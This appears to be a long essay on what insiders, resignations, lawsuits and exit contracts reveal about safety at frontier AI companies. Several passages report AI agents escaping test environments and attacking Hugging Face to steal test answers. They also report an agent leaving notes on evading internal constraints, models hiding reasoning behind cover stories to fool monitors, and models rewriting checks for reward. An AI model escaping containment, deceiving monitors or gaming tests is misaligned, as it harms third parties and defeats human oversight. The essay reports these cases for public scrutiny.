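The people who stayed had mostly said nothing publicly about previous resignations. This time Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend), wrote that "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He also said that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and was not clearly on track to get one. Marks, who leads another safety team there, posted in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Marks wrote that researchers could "nudge" AI systems towards better behaviour but had no reliable way to align them.

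The endorsements, like the list of names that Rittenhouse read out at the emergency cooling hearings, are better evidence of expert opinion than of the danger itself. Hubinger's 10 per cent is a personal estimate that no measurement has confirmed. The cognitive scientist Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, made the same distinction about Coxon's statements. Marcus thought Coxon was well placed to report what people at the two companies believed, but considered some of the warning to be speculation outside Coxon's expertise and rejected the idea that AI would wipe out humanity by 2030.

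This level of concern was not entirely new. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers in which the typical respondent gave a 5 per cent chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome, and 10 per cent when asked about losing control of AI. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers had signed a letter asking for tools to slow down automated AI development. The more informative part of Hubinger's post was the admission that Anthropic had no plan clearly on track, because a company's head of alignment science is much better placed to know that than the probability of extinction.

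Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then told CNN that "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". General Electric responded very differently to its three engineers in 1976. Amodei accepted most of Coxon's diagnosis but disputed his remedy. Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving AI capabilities might be necessary. Amodei had just published an essay on pacing AI development, and he said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

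An insider's warning that a product could be catastrophic is less valuable when the chief executive already agrees. Rosen's and Lauben's evidence was damaging because it contradicted the AEC's public claim that its experts were satisfied. Outsiders would learn more from hearing how an AI company decides that a particular model is safe enough, and whether it has ever overruled the people who disagreed.

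### Objections to Coxon as a witness

Critics attacked Coxon's motives, as General Electric's supporters had attacked those of Bridenbaugh, Hubbard and Minor. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, accepted that Coxon was sincere and technically able, but argued that he had feared advanced AI long before he joined either company and had an organised network helping him with publicity. Sceptics noticed that the Wall Street Journal published an interview eighteen minutes before the posts appeared, which suggests that he had briefed the paper in advance. Pollard did the same with CBS, and the General Electric engineers planned their announcement with a ballot campaign, but such publicity is weak evidence of whether a claim is true.

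Goertzel's point about timing is better. If Coxon already expected disaster before he worked at a lab, his leaving is weaker evidence that something inside is alarming than if he had joined as an optimist. But this applies only to his own judgment, not to what he reported about colleagues, which they then confirmed under their own names.

Coxon's financial position makes him more credible. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, and so gave up a stake in a company that was about to go public. He still held shares in OpenAI, which he had criticised just as sharply.

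### What followed

The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the resignation with uniting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind one bill. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quotes a House Democrat as saying that Congress should "act with urgency". Coxon's resignation was only part of the cause. Senator Bernie Sanders was already drafting a bill to pause AI development, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026) that earlier warnings had faded because conditions were not yet right for them to spread. Conditions had changed by September, after models produced startling mathematical results and some attacked real companies over the summer.

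These attacks were the most concrete evidence available that autumn, and the companies had announced them themselves. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) recounts that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed, about a week apart, that models under internal test had broken out of their test environments and into real computer systems. One of the victims was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 17 September, PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026) reported that OpenAI had found six more cases of "concerning or unexpected" behaviour. The AEC, by contrast, had tried to keep the failed Idaho cooling tests quiet. An attack on another company is probably harder to conceal than a bad result in one's own laboratory, so the announcements do not show how open the companies are about problems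 that stay internal.

On 30 September, Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee and published his remarks in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026). He said that AI already wrote almost all the code at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, and guessed that there was about a 50 per cent chance that they would automate the whole research process by the end of 2028. He compared the roughly one thousand AI agents that attacked Hugging Face with the groups hundreds of times larger that such automation would involve. The companies can confirm his claim about code, but the 2028 date is a forecast. Kokotajlo is a professional forecaster, but he had left OpenAI more than two years before he testified.

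The New York City Council held a hearing five days later. Its Speaker, Julie Menin, had urged AI whistleblowers to testify on a package of safety bills, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026), and Coxon came at her request. Gioino (2026), in *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*, reports that the witnesses included a former OpenAI researcher who called the companies' safety fixes "duct tape" that might fall off later. The exchange with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which all attended, was probably more useful. Stan (2026), in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*, reports that none of them could put a number on the worst-case risk. They may have been honest, since nobody has a sound method for calculating it. But legislators were left with Hubinger's personal estimate of 10 per cent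 and no official figure to compare it with, whereas the state's engineers at Indian Point could at least check the NRC's flawed tornado estimate.

### Robinson and the safety reports

David Robinson was better placed than Coxon to reveal something checkable. He spent three and a half years at OpenAI, led its safety team's transparency work, and oversaw the safety reports for twelve launches. These public reports, usually called system cards, describe how the company tested a model and what safeguards it added. *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Robinson also led the drafting of the current version of OpenAI's safety framework, the published rules for deciding when a model is too risky to proceed with.

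Robinson announced his resignation on 3 October in an essay for The Atlantic. He wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI moved from one launch to the next too quickly to take enough care. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his central argument. He said that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", releasing a product, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. He argued that this method guarantees occasional failures, which grow as the systems become more capable.

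Pollard, at the NRC, and Robinson had each helped produce a document meant to assure the public that a product was safe, so each knew what his document left out. But Pollard worked for a regulator reviewing another organization's plant, while Robinson worked for the company that built and tested the model, wrote the report and decided whether to release the model. His position was like that of a reactor applicant's employee, except that no licensing board had to review his report before the model could launch.

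Pollard pointed to particular valves that the Indian Point safety report had passed over, so New York's engineers could check his complaint. To do the same, Robinson would have had to pick one of the twelve launches, quote its safety report, and describe a test result or objection that the report omitted. He chose to write about culture instead, which he considered a deeper problem than any particular rule or missing law.

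This diagnosis may well be right, but a company can answer it without conceding or refuting anything. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) gives OpenAI's answer that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, which a company can do while still hurrying.

Robinson's claim about trial and error is easier to test, because it implies that failures should keep occurring and become more serious. The Hugging Face attack and the further cases that OpenAI disclosed in September fit the claim but do not prove it, because the number of known incidents also rises when a company looks harder for them or reports more of what it finds. A reasonable defence of trial and error is that ordinary use exposes faults that no laboratory test would, but this is much more persuasive when the failures are small enough to recover from.

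Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that Robinson wanted AI companies to adopt the rigour of nuclear plants. Robinson presumably meant the nuclear industry's later habits, because in the 1970s it also relied on trial and error to learn about the Mark I containment.

Some readers doubted his motives. One commenter quoted in the Chinese article proposed that everyone who leaves an AI company on grounds of conscience should have to disclose how many shares they own and how many they have sold. That rule would be useful, although the disclosures could be interpreted in more than one way. A leaver who still holds shares loses money if the warning hurts the company. One who has sold them can speak without that risk, but may have delayed the warning until after the sale.

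### Three dismissals over sensitive information

In early October OpenAI confirmed that it had parted with three employees, reportedly safety researchers. Its spokesperson said an investigation had confirmed that they mishandled sensitive company information outside established procedures. That information may have included documents, but the three did not publish it. Nobody has reported a link to Robinson's departure.

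Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist until July, objected that the company had said too little. He did not think safety researchers should be free to reveal any technical secret they liked, but 凤凰网 quotes him arguing that whether the dismissals were justified depended heavily on the kind of information involved. Most people would side with OpenAI if it was the recipe for a new model, but many would not if it was a worrying test result. OpenAI did not say which it was, so the public cannot tell. Serving staff at Anthropic, meanwhile, had endorsed a warning about human extinction under their own names. The companies seem to tolerate staff voicing alarming opinions more readily than moving the files an outsider would need to check those opinions.

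### What unnamed staff told Axios

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios on 24 November, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest models could be released safely, and that the models had become difficult, "if not impossible", to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

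The sources blamed two developments. One is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards for passing tests. For example, a company might reward a model for getting a faulty program to pass its checks. The model can repair the program or quietly rewrite the checks. If rewriting them earns the same reward for less effort, training will encourage it, and a more capable model will find more such shortcuts.

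The other development makes the shortcuts harder to catch. Models have usually written out their reasoning before acting, and the main safeguard has been a human or automatic monitor that could spot a line about rewriting the checks. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning entirely or written a "cover story". In the invented case, the monitor would read a sensible plan for repairing the program and let it through, and the model's cheating would go undetected.

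An outsider cannot verify any of this directly, because the models are unreleased, the sources are anonymous, and the article gives no test results or rates. The NRC's boards, which distrusted unnamed sources, would probably have given these accounts no weight. Still, two dozen sources are much harder to dismiss than one, particularly when they come from two rival companies. The claim that the internal models are far stronger than the public ones also has public support and is easy to believe, because an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old.

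The account is also useful as a lead. To know that a model's stated reasoning misrepresented what it did or computed, somebody must have compared the two. Records of that comparison presumably exist, and an investigator with the power to demand documents could request them by describing them, as intervenors did through discovery.

Neither company denied the account in the statements Mills quotes. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security. Nolan notes that executives at both companies had argued that more powerful models tend to follow their users' intentions better most of the time. The staff accounts are compatible with this, because a model that nearly always behaves well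 can still be dangerous if it conceals the cases where it doesn't.

Some employees favoured keeping the strongest models inside the companies and selling only products built on them. Anthropic had a good point about this, since the models that attacked Hugging Face were also unreleased. This policy would also make outsiders more dependent on insiders. Independent researchers can test a public model for weaknesses, but for an internal one they would have to rely on what the company published and what its staff would disclose.

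### Whether concerned staff should leave

By October the debate had turned to what worried employees should do. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, argued in an open letter on 8 October, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), that the companies' safety work was not doing enough to slow a dangerous race and sometimes conflicted with the aim of making the next model easier to ship. He admitted that he had long dismissed the risks because he loved his work, and suspected that others were making the same mistake. He rejected the argument that each company must build more powerful systems first because its rivals would be worse, since he thought none of them was prepared to build such systems safely.

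Bengio conceded the best reason for staying, which is that employees have "access to vastly more information and resources than the public does". He was also recruiting for his own non-profit, LawZero, which is trying to build AI that is safe by design. The governments of Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. He was open about this interest, and it does not make his argument wrong.

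His main concern was to slow the race, but the choice also affects how much the public learns. People who leave can speak more freely, and Kokotajlo told the Senate that he had resigned partly for that reason. But what they know about AI companies soon goes out of date. A reactor engineer who left General Electric in 1976 could still understand a safety analysis five years later. Kokotajlo quoted a public statement by Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, to describe conditions inside the companies in September 2026.

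Current employees can see the current evidence, but many say nothing about it. Coxon described "an atmosphere of almost resignation" among former colleagues, who had accepted that the race would happen and tried only to do their own part as safely as possible. The laboratory scientists who doubted the AEC's rules spoke up when Myron Cherry questioned them, but current researchers at OpenAI or Anthropic usually have to volunteer their doubts.

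If every worried employee left, as Bengio advises, there would soon be nobody inside to confirm what former staff said or to tell a reporter about the next unreleased model. Coxon's warning spread as far as it did largely because Hubinger and Marks were still employees when they endorsed it. The public probably learns most when some people leave and others stay and are willing to talk. Whether those who stay also make the models safer is a separate question, and Bengio may be right that they do not do so fast enough.

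### Whether the leavers are typical

One objection to all this evidence is that people who resign over safety are not a representative sample of the staff. Suppose 100 of a company's 1,000 employees think it is reckless, and ten of them resign and say so. Everyone who resigns publicly will then have called the company reckless, although the other 900 employees disagree. The same applies to people who contact a reporter, so Mills's two dozen sources may have come from a worried minority.

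One reply is that those who stay are not a representative sample either, since they hold shares, enjoy the work, and could have left if they found it intolerable. Another is that the number of worried staff is evidently not tiny, given the 1,300 signatures in July and Marks's remark that concern increases with seniority. These points help only somewhat, because the July letter asked for the means to slow automated AI development, a milder position than Coxon's, and Marks was giving an impression.

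The objection is serious when a witness offers a judgment such as "the company is irresponsible", because it then matters how many well-informed people agree. It hardly matters when the witness reports a specific fact. If Saunders was right that hundreds of engineers could have stolen GPT-4, it makes no difference that most of his colleagues were content. Similarly, Indian Point's steam pipes had single valves regardless of how many NRC engineers shared Pollard's opinion.

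A staff survey would be a straightforward way to check the judgments. The NRC's inspector general has surveyed that agency's staff about dissent, and an independent, anonymous survey at the frontier developers could ask employees whether they think the strongest models are under control and whether they know of a safety objection that managers overruled. The results would reveal far more about opinion inside the companies than another resignation.

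## Internal AI company documents in courts and investigations

A staff survey would show what people inside an AI company believe, but outsiders usually have to sue to see the records behind those beliefs. AI models don't go through licensing hearings on safety, so outsiders have to sue over something else, such as a broken promise or a copied newspaper article, and use discovery to get the records relevant to that claim.

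The legal claim in a lawsuit limits which internal documents the plaintiff can demand. A newspaper suing an AI company over copyright can demand records of the articles used to train a model. It would struggle to get a report on whether the same model had hidden its reasoning from a monitor, because that has nothing to do with copying. State attorneys general can demand more, because they can subpoena a company before suing it and consumer protection law covers false statements about safety. The public depends on leaks for documents that neither lawsuits nor investigations bring out.

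Most of the litigation so far concerns OpenAI. In mid-October 2026 it faced about 80 state and personal injury suits and 29 copyright suits, by the unofficial count in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026).

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years, when it was a nonprofit. He later sued, accusing its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, of turning it into a for-profit business without his knowledge. Fortune (2026) reported that he wanted $150 billion paid to a charitable trust and the company's for-profit structure undone.

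On 11 April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked the court in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company to accept an amicus brief, in which people outside a case offer the judge information or argument. The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig represented them. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) reports that they accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit roots and that one called Altman a "person of low integrity". They mainly argued that taking control away from the nonprofit "would fundamentally violate its mission", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Ex-OpenAI Staff Oppose Startup Overhaul in Musk Legal Fight* (2025).

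The judge refused the brief because it contained factual assertions and did not help with the legal questions she had to answer. She was deciding whether to dismiss the suit, and at that stage a court assumes that the plaintiff's facts are true and asks only whether they would amount to a valid claim. The reason was sound, but it shows how little room a court has for an insider who simply turns up. What former employees mostly have to offer is facts, and a court takes those from witnesses whom the parties call. (OpenAI finished its restructuring that October, and Florida's lawyers later described the nonprofit as still governing the group.)

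Musk's lawyers got much more from people who had to answer. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, gave a deposition (sworn testimony before a trial) about the memos he had sent the board before it dismissed Altman for a few days in November 2023. Sutskever had written that Altman "exhibits a consistent pattern of lying". Tasha McCauley, a former director, testified to a "toxic culture of lying". Brockman had to read the jury entries from his journal, including a remark that "maybe we should just flip to a for-profit". Brockman was not a dissident, and his journal, like the Reed Report, was not written for his company's opponents.

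After a three-week trial in Oakland, California, the nine jurors took two hours on 18 May 2026 to find that Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims, so no court decided whether Altman had deceived the board or whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose. The evidence stayed public, including Brockman's journals and, SFist (2026) noted, some embarrassing messages between Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, both of whom run competitors of OpenAI.

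Nearly all of this evidence concerned who should control OpenAI and profit from it, so it bears only indirectly on the safety of the company's models. The board was supposed to supervise the company, but McCauley testified that the directors "did not have a high confidence at all" that they were getting honest information. Directors in that position cannot reliably judge whether a model is fit to release. But her testimony does not show that any particular model was unsafe, and Musk's lawyers had little reason to look for evidence of an unsafe model because their claim was about a charity.

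### The copyright cases

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to train ChatGPT. On 18 November 2024 it asked the court to make Suchir Balaji a "custodian", a person whose files must be searched for evidence. Balaji had left OpenAI that August after nearly four years. According to Legal Dive, the newspaper argued that he would have "unique and relevant documents" supporting its claim that OpenAI had infringed copyright wilfully, which can greatly increase the damages. The request does not establish what the documents contained. Balaji died soon afterwards, and although the plaintiffs could still seek his files, they could not question him about them.

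Former employees can be useful in this way even if they are unwilling or have no criticism of the company. In November 2025, authors suing OpenAI asked the court to make the company search the documents of Jack Clark and Daniela Amodei, who left in 2020 and helped found Anthropic. Bloomberg Law's *Authors Suing OpenAI Over ChatGPT Want Anthropic Founders' Files* (2025) quotes the plaintiffs as complaining of "significant gaps in discovery".

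The newspapers and authors learned of Brockman's journal when documents in Musk's suit became public, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times, Authors Seek OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). On 30 January 2026 they asked for portions of it, arguing that these would help the court decide whether OpenAI's training methods were lawful. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang granted the request in March. She also ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million records of its models' output from before it installed a filter to stop them repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

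In this case, a public court file revealed that a document existed and who had written it, information that might otherwise have come from an informant. The judge's order gave the pages to the plaintiffs but not to the public.

Discovery also relies on a company to search its own files properly. In July 2026, the Times and sixteen other media organisations told the court that OpenAI was withholding evidence and asked for penalties, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI* (2026). Outsiders struggle to prove such an accusation unless another case, or somebody who has seen the files, reveals what is missing.

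None of these requests was about the dangers that worried Coxon or Robinson. The output records can show how often a model reproduced a newspaper article, but they are poor evidence of how an unreleased model behaved in a test.

### What Florida's complaint rests on

Florida's suit of 1 June 2026 dealt more directly with safety. The state accused OpenAI, and Altman personally, of falsely marketing ChatGPT as safe and reliable and of creating a public nuisance (a harm to the community at large). The claim partly concerned whether OpenAI had tested its models adequately.

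The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) makes its allegations about OpenAI's public statements from personal knowledge and all others "upon information and belief", meaning that the state's lawyers believed them but did not claim to know them first-hand. It cites no internal document or former employee as the state's own source, but it uses a great deal of insider evidence from the Musk case, former employees' public remarks and an April 2026 New Yorker article based on more than a hundred interviews.

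| What Florida alleges | Where the information began | How it reached Florida |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI planned the launch party for its GPT-4o model before it knew whether the model was safe | An unnamed employee | A news report of July 2024 |
| The team working on control of very advanced AI got 1 to 2 per cent of the company's computing power, not the promised 20 | Apparently researchers on the team | The New Yorker |
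| Altman said that legal advice had excused a model from safety review, which puzzled the company's own general counsel | The general counsel's written reply | The New Yorker |
| Altman misled executives and directors about safety procedures | Sutskever's memos | His deposition, posted online |
| Directors could not trust what management told them | McCauley | Press coverage of her testimony |
| Brockman asked himself what would "take me to $1B" | His journal | Press coverage of the Musk trial |

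The computing power figure is the most useful item, since Leike's public complaint in 2024 gave no figure. OpenAI presumably has records of which projects used which machines, so Florida could settle the question by requesting them in discovery. The dispute about legal advice is also easy to check, because it concerns a named official's answer about a single review.

Florida puts more emphasis on GPT-4o. It says that OpenAI moved the launch up to the day before a Google release in spring 2024, gave the model one week of evaluation when it needed months, and overruled staff who wanted longer. The company's preparedness team, which tests for catastrophic risks, later called the process "squeezed" and "not the best way to do it", which is good evidence that OpenAI hurried.

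It is weaker evidence that the hurry caused the deaths the complaint describes. A test for catastrophic risks might not cover how a model talks to a suicidal teenager. Florida also blames much of the harm on the model's tendency to flatter users, but it dates that feature to 2025, so longer testing in 2024 could not have found it. More time might have exposed other dangers, since the staff reportedly wanted to look for harm to users as well. Florida adds in a footnote that the rushed review led Sutskever and Leike to leave, but it cites no source for this, and Leike's public statement was about the company's priorities more generally.

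The same few remarks appear in private suits. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) repeats the sentence about the launch party and Leike's line about "shiny products". Two complaints that quote the same unnamed employee still have only one witness, and the lawyers may not know who it is. At a trial, Florida would generally have to produce that person or a record from the time, because a newspaper quotation does not normally prove that the event it describes happened. But a complaint only has to allege enough for the case to proceed to discovery, and published remarks by former staff can be enough for that.

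### A leak about the Hugging Face attack

Investigators can also get records without a lawsuit or a leak. In June 2026, 42 attorneys general opened a joint investigation of OpenAI, and New York's attorney general served a subpoena for documents on the company's treatment of children and old people, its deep-learning models and its internal policies. OpenAI said it was cooperating, according to The Next Web (2026). A subpoena this broad, like a request for everything on emergency cooling, may produce so many documents that investigators miss the important ones.

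Leaked information made a later request much more specific. In July, an OpenAI agent being tested broke into Hugging Face's systems, and both companies published accounts of the attack. On 24 July, Reuters added details from unnamed sources. Ten days later, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and fourteen others wrote to Altman.

The attorneys general took their outline of the attack largely from the companies. OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking ability with some of the usual safeguards off. An agent being tested escaped through a software flaw and carried out more than 17,000 actions against Hugging Face to steal the answers to its test. The attorneys general wrote that OpenAI learned its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI.

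Reuters was their source for three further claims:

- an agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to get free of OpenAI's internal constraints
- in earlier tests, monitoring systems had been disconnected
- OpenAI ran so many evaluations at once that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data

The attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of material, including the notes. The notes came from a separate incident, so a demand for records of the Hugging Face attack might not have covered them. Once Reuters had described them, investigators could ask for them almost by name. Another category covered any "concerns, complaints, or recommendations" about extra safeguards for testing, which should include any researcher's warning that nobody was watching the agents closely enough.

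All this material bears directly on the safety of an unreleased frontier model. The letter asked OpenAI to keep the records and warned that destroying them could lead to penalties if a lawsuit followed, but it did not oblige the company to hand anything over. Even without the leak, the companies' own announcements would probably have prompted some official response. The claims themselves are also incomplete. For example, the passage about disconnected monitoring does not specify whether the cause was a model, an employee or a fault, and these possibilities have very different implications.

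The attorneys general also demanded that OpenAI stop evaluating its models on advanced hacking until it could show that it could do so in a controlled way. This demand is harder to judge than the request for records, because such tests had just caused damage but are also how a company learns what its models can do. A company that stopped testing would have fewer results to disclose.

### The suits of October and November

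Six of the fifteen states that signed the letter sued OpenAI on 14 October, as did Arizona and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) points out that the states shared counsel and that large passages of the complaints are identical. The eight suits therefore provide less independent confirmation than eight separately prepared complaints would.

Most of the allegations concern ordinary users, especially children. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports that Iowa's complaint cites earlier lawsuits by parents. Parents can bring such cases without insiders because families often have the conversations themselves. Adam Raine's parents, for instance, could quote what ChatGPT had told their 16-year-old son before his suicide, but nobody outside OpenAI has a comparable record of how an unreleased model behaves.

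Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the states also accused OpenAI of creating agents that hacked other companies, lied to people and wrote themselves new mission instructions. The last accusation resembles the notes that Reuters had described, so Reuters's sources may have influenced the suits as well as the August letter. It is unclear whether the states had their own evidence from former employees or confidential documents.

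OpenAI answered that it was reviewing "misaligned models" and had found nothing close to the July incident. That may be true, but outsiders cannot check it, just as they could not check the NRC's assurances about the Reed Report.

Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reported that some of the states want courts to restrict the development of self-improving AI unless its alignment with human values can be demonstrated. If a judge considered this demand, OpenAI would have to produce evidence that its models were safe, and the states' lawyers could question its researchers about that evidence under oath. This would resemble a reactor hearing. It may never happen, because consumer protection law mainly covers what companies sell and how they describe it, and a judge may doubt that it governs how they train unreleased models.

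California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, brought a similar case in November. It accused the company of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

### The arguments for secrecy

A company ordered to hand over documents can still try to keep them from the public. Parties usually exchange confidential records under a protective order, and outsiders see only what somebody files openly or reads out in court. In the copyright litigation, OpenAI asked Wang to seal parts of some filings, saying they contained "proprietary information" and "highly sensitive technological markers that pose data security threats". The publishers also asked for some sealing. Wang refused both sides' requests in July 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Can’t Shield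 ‘Sensitive’ Files From Public Eye in IP Suit* (2025).

The argument from trade secrets is probably stronger for AI than it was for reactors. General Electric's rivals could not have built a reactor from the Reed Report. A description of a training method may give a competitor much of what it needs, and a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, amounts to the model itself. But the most telling records in these cases are memos, a journal and test results, and a judge can allow lawyers to read those without exposing the weights. (The attorneys general did ask OpenAI to preserve "all materials" on the unreleased model, which taken literally would include its weights.)

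Disclosed documents could also be misused. A complete record of how an agent escaped from its test environment could serve as instructions for attacking other systems, and a test of whether a model can help somebody make a biological weapon might contain dangerous answers. These are good reasons to remove the method, or to show it only to experts who have agreed not to pass it on, as the Black Fox agreement did with General Electric's extracts, but not to hide that a test failed or that a researcher objected. Hugging Face published a technical timeline of the July attack, so it evidently thought it could disclose a good deal safely.

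OpenAI has also appealed to its users' privacy. In November 2025 the court ordered it to give the Times and the other plaintiffs 20 million ChatGPT conversations. Its lawyers replied in a letter, quoted in Willison (2025), that courts do not let people who sue Google "dig through the private emails of tens of millions of Gmail users". OpenAI (2025) filed a formal objection twelve days later.

The privacy concern is serious because users are not part of the dispute, and many of them tell ChatGPT things they would not tell a friend. But plaintiffs need a large sample to measure how often a model reproduces their work. A company can remove names before handing over the conversations, though people also identify themselves by what they write. Wang's March 2026 order for 88 million records suggests that she did not consider scale alone a reason to refuse. Users' privacy is also no reason to withhold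 memos between staff.

Protective orders can also keep safety evidence from people who could use it, even after the company has given it to an opposing party in a lawsuit, because they commonly restrict the documents to use in that case. A copyright lawyer who found an alarming test result among OpenAI's files would normally need the company's consent or the judge's permission before showing it to a regulator.

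## Contracts and laws that silence or protect AI staff

A judge's order limits what lawyers can do with an AI company's files, and the employees who wrote those files have usually signed contracts that restrict them too. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit terms also put departing employees' savings at risk.

### How an exit contract suppresses evidence

A confidentiality clause forbids an employee to share private information, such as the result of a failed test, but still allows them to call the company reckless. A non-disparagement clause forbids such criticism, even if it rests entirely on public facts. To enforce either clause, a company would normally have to sue, and few companies want to argue in open court that a safety researcher should have kept quiet. OpenAI had an easier method, because its staff earned much of their pay in equity that vested, or became theirs, over several years.

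Willison (2024) quotes the report by the news site Vox that exposed the terms on 17 May. Departing employees who refused to sign the exit agreement, or who signed and then broke it, could lose all their vested equity, probably worth millions of dollars. The agreement banned criticism for life, and even admitting that the agreement existed would violate it.

That last term made it much harder for outsiders to judge the company. Suppose ten safety researchers leave and only one criticises the company. The other nine may be content, or they may have signed the agreement. To outsiders who don't know the agreement exists, their silence looks like evidence that the critic is wrong.

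Sam Altman answered that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. In a post that Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces, he added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Vox then published corporate documents with his signature that gave the company this power. In two cases Vox reviewed, departing employees had seven days to sign. Those who refused also risked being excluded from the occasional events where staff could sell their units, and equity in a private company is hard to sell any other way. Altman may well have signed the documents without reading them closely. But the threat could still put pressure on departing employees even if OpenAI never carried it out, since they had to decide whether to sign without knowing whether it would.

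Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, risking equity that Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) put at nearly $2 million in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*.

### What OpenAI withdrew

On 23 May 2024 OpenAI wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was releasing most of them from the ban on criticising it. The ban remained where the company had also promised not to criticise the employee.

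A contributor to *OpenAI Fallout*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, noticed that nobody had confirmed that every former employee received the release message. Anyone who had not received it would still be unable to say so. This was speculation, but the worry was reasonable because outsiders could not check the release.

Whistleblowers also took the dispute to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. In a complaint that became public in July 2024, they alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up the rewards the SEC pays to informants. An SEC rule forbids companies to use contracts to stop people from reporting possible securities violations. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected such reports and that it had already changed its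 exit terms. The SEC's rule helps an employee who thinks the company has misled investors, but not necessarily one who thinks only that a model is dangerous.

OpenAI said it was removing the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers, and later in 2024 it published a policy on raising concerns that included an anonymous hotline. Anthropic, which had also used such clauses in some exit agreements, promised in its October 2024 safety framework that none would prevent a person from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause existed. These promises removed most of the restriction on opinions but left confidentiality in place, so a former researcher who calls either company reckless may still be unable to disclose the test result that would support the charge.

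### What the Right to Warn letter asked for

The signatories of the *Right to Warn* letter of June 2024 wanted more than the end of non-disparagement. They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", and asked AI companies for four commitments:

1. to make no agreement that bans criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested equity
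2. to give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent body with relevant expertise
3. to let staff raise concerns with the public as well, provided that they protect trade secrets
4. not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed

The fourth request was the most radical, because it would have let an employee publish a document the company wanted to keep secret. The signatories accepted that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process if one existed, but thought employees should be free to go public if none did. Later American laws have done the most about the second request and very little about the fourth.

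### Dangers that break no law

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, so how much they protect depends on how much the law forbids. Section 210, the 1978 provision for nuclear workers, covered a great deal because the NRC had detailed rules on reactors. A bad weld or a missing test often broke one of those rules, so a worker could report it as a possible violation even if nobody yet knew whether it was dangerous. An AI researcher who thinks a model has had too little testing may have no rule to cite.

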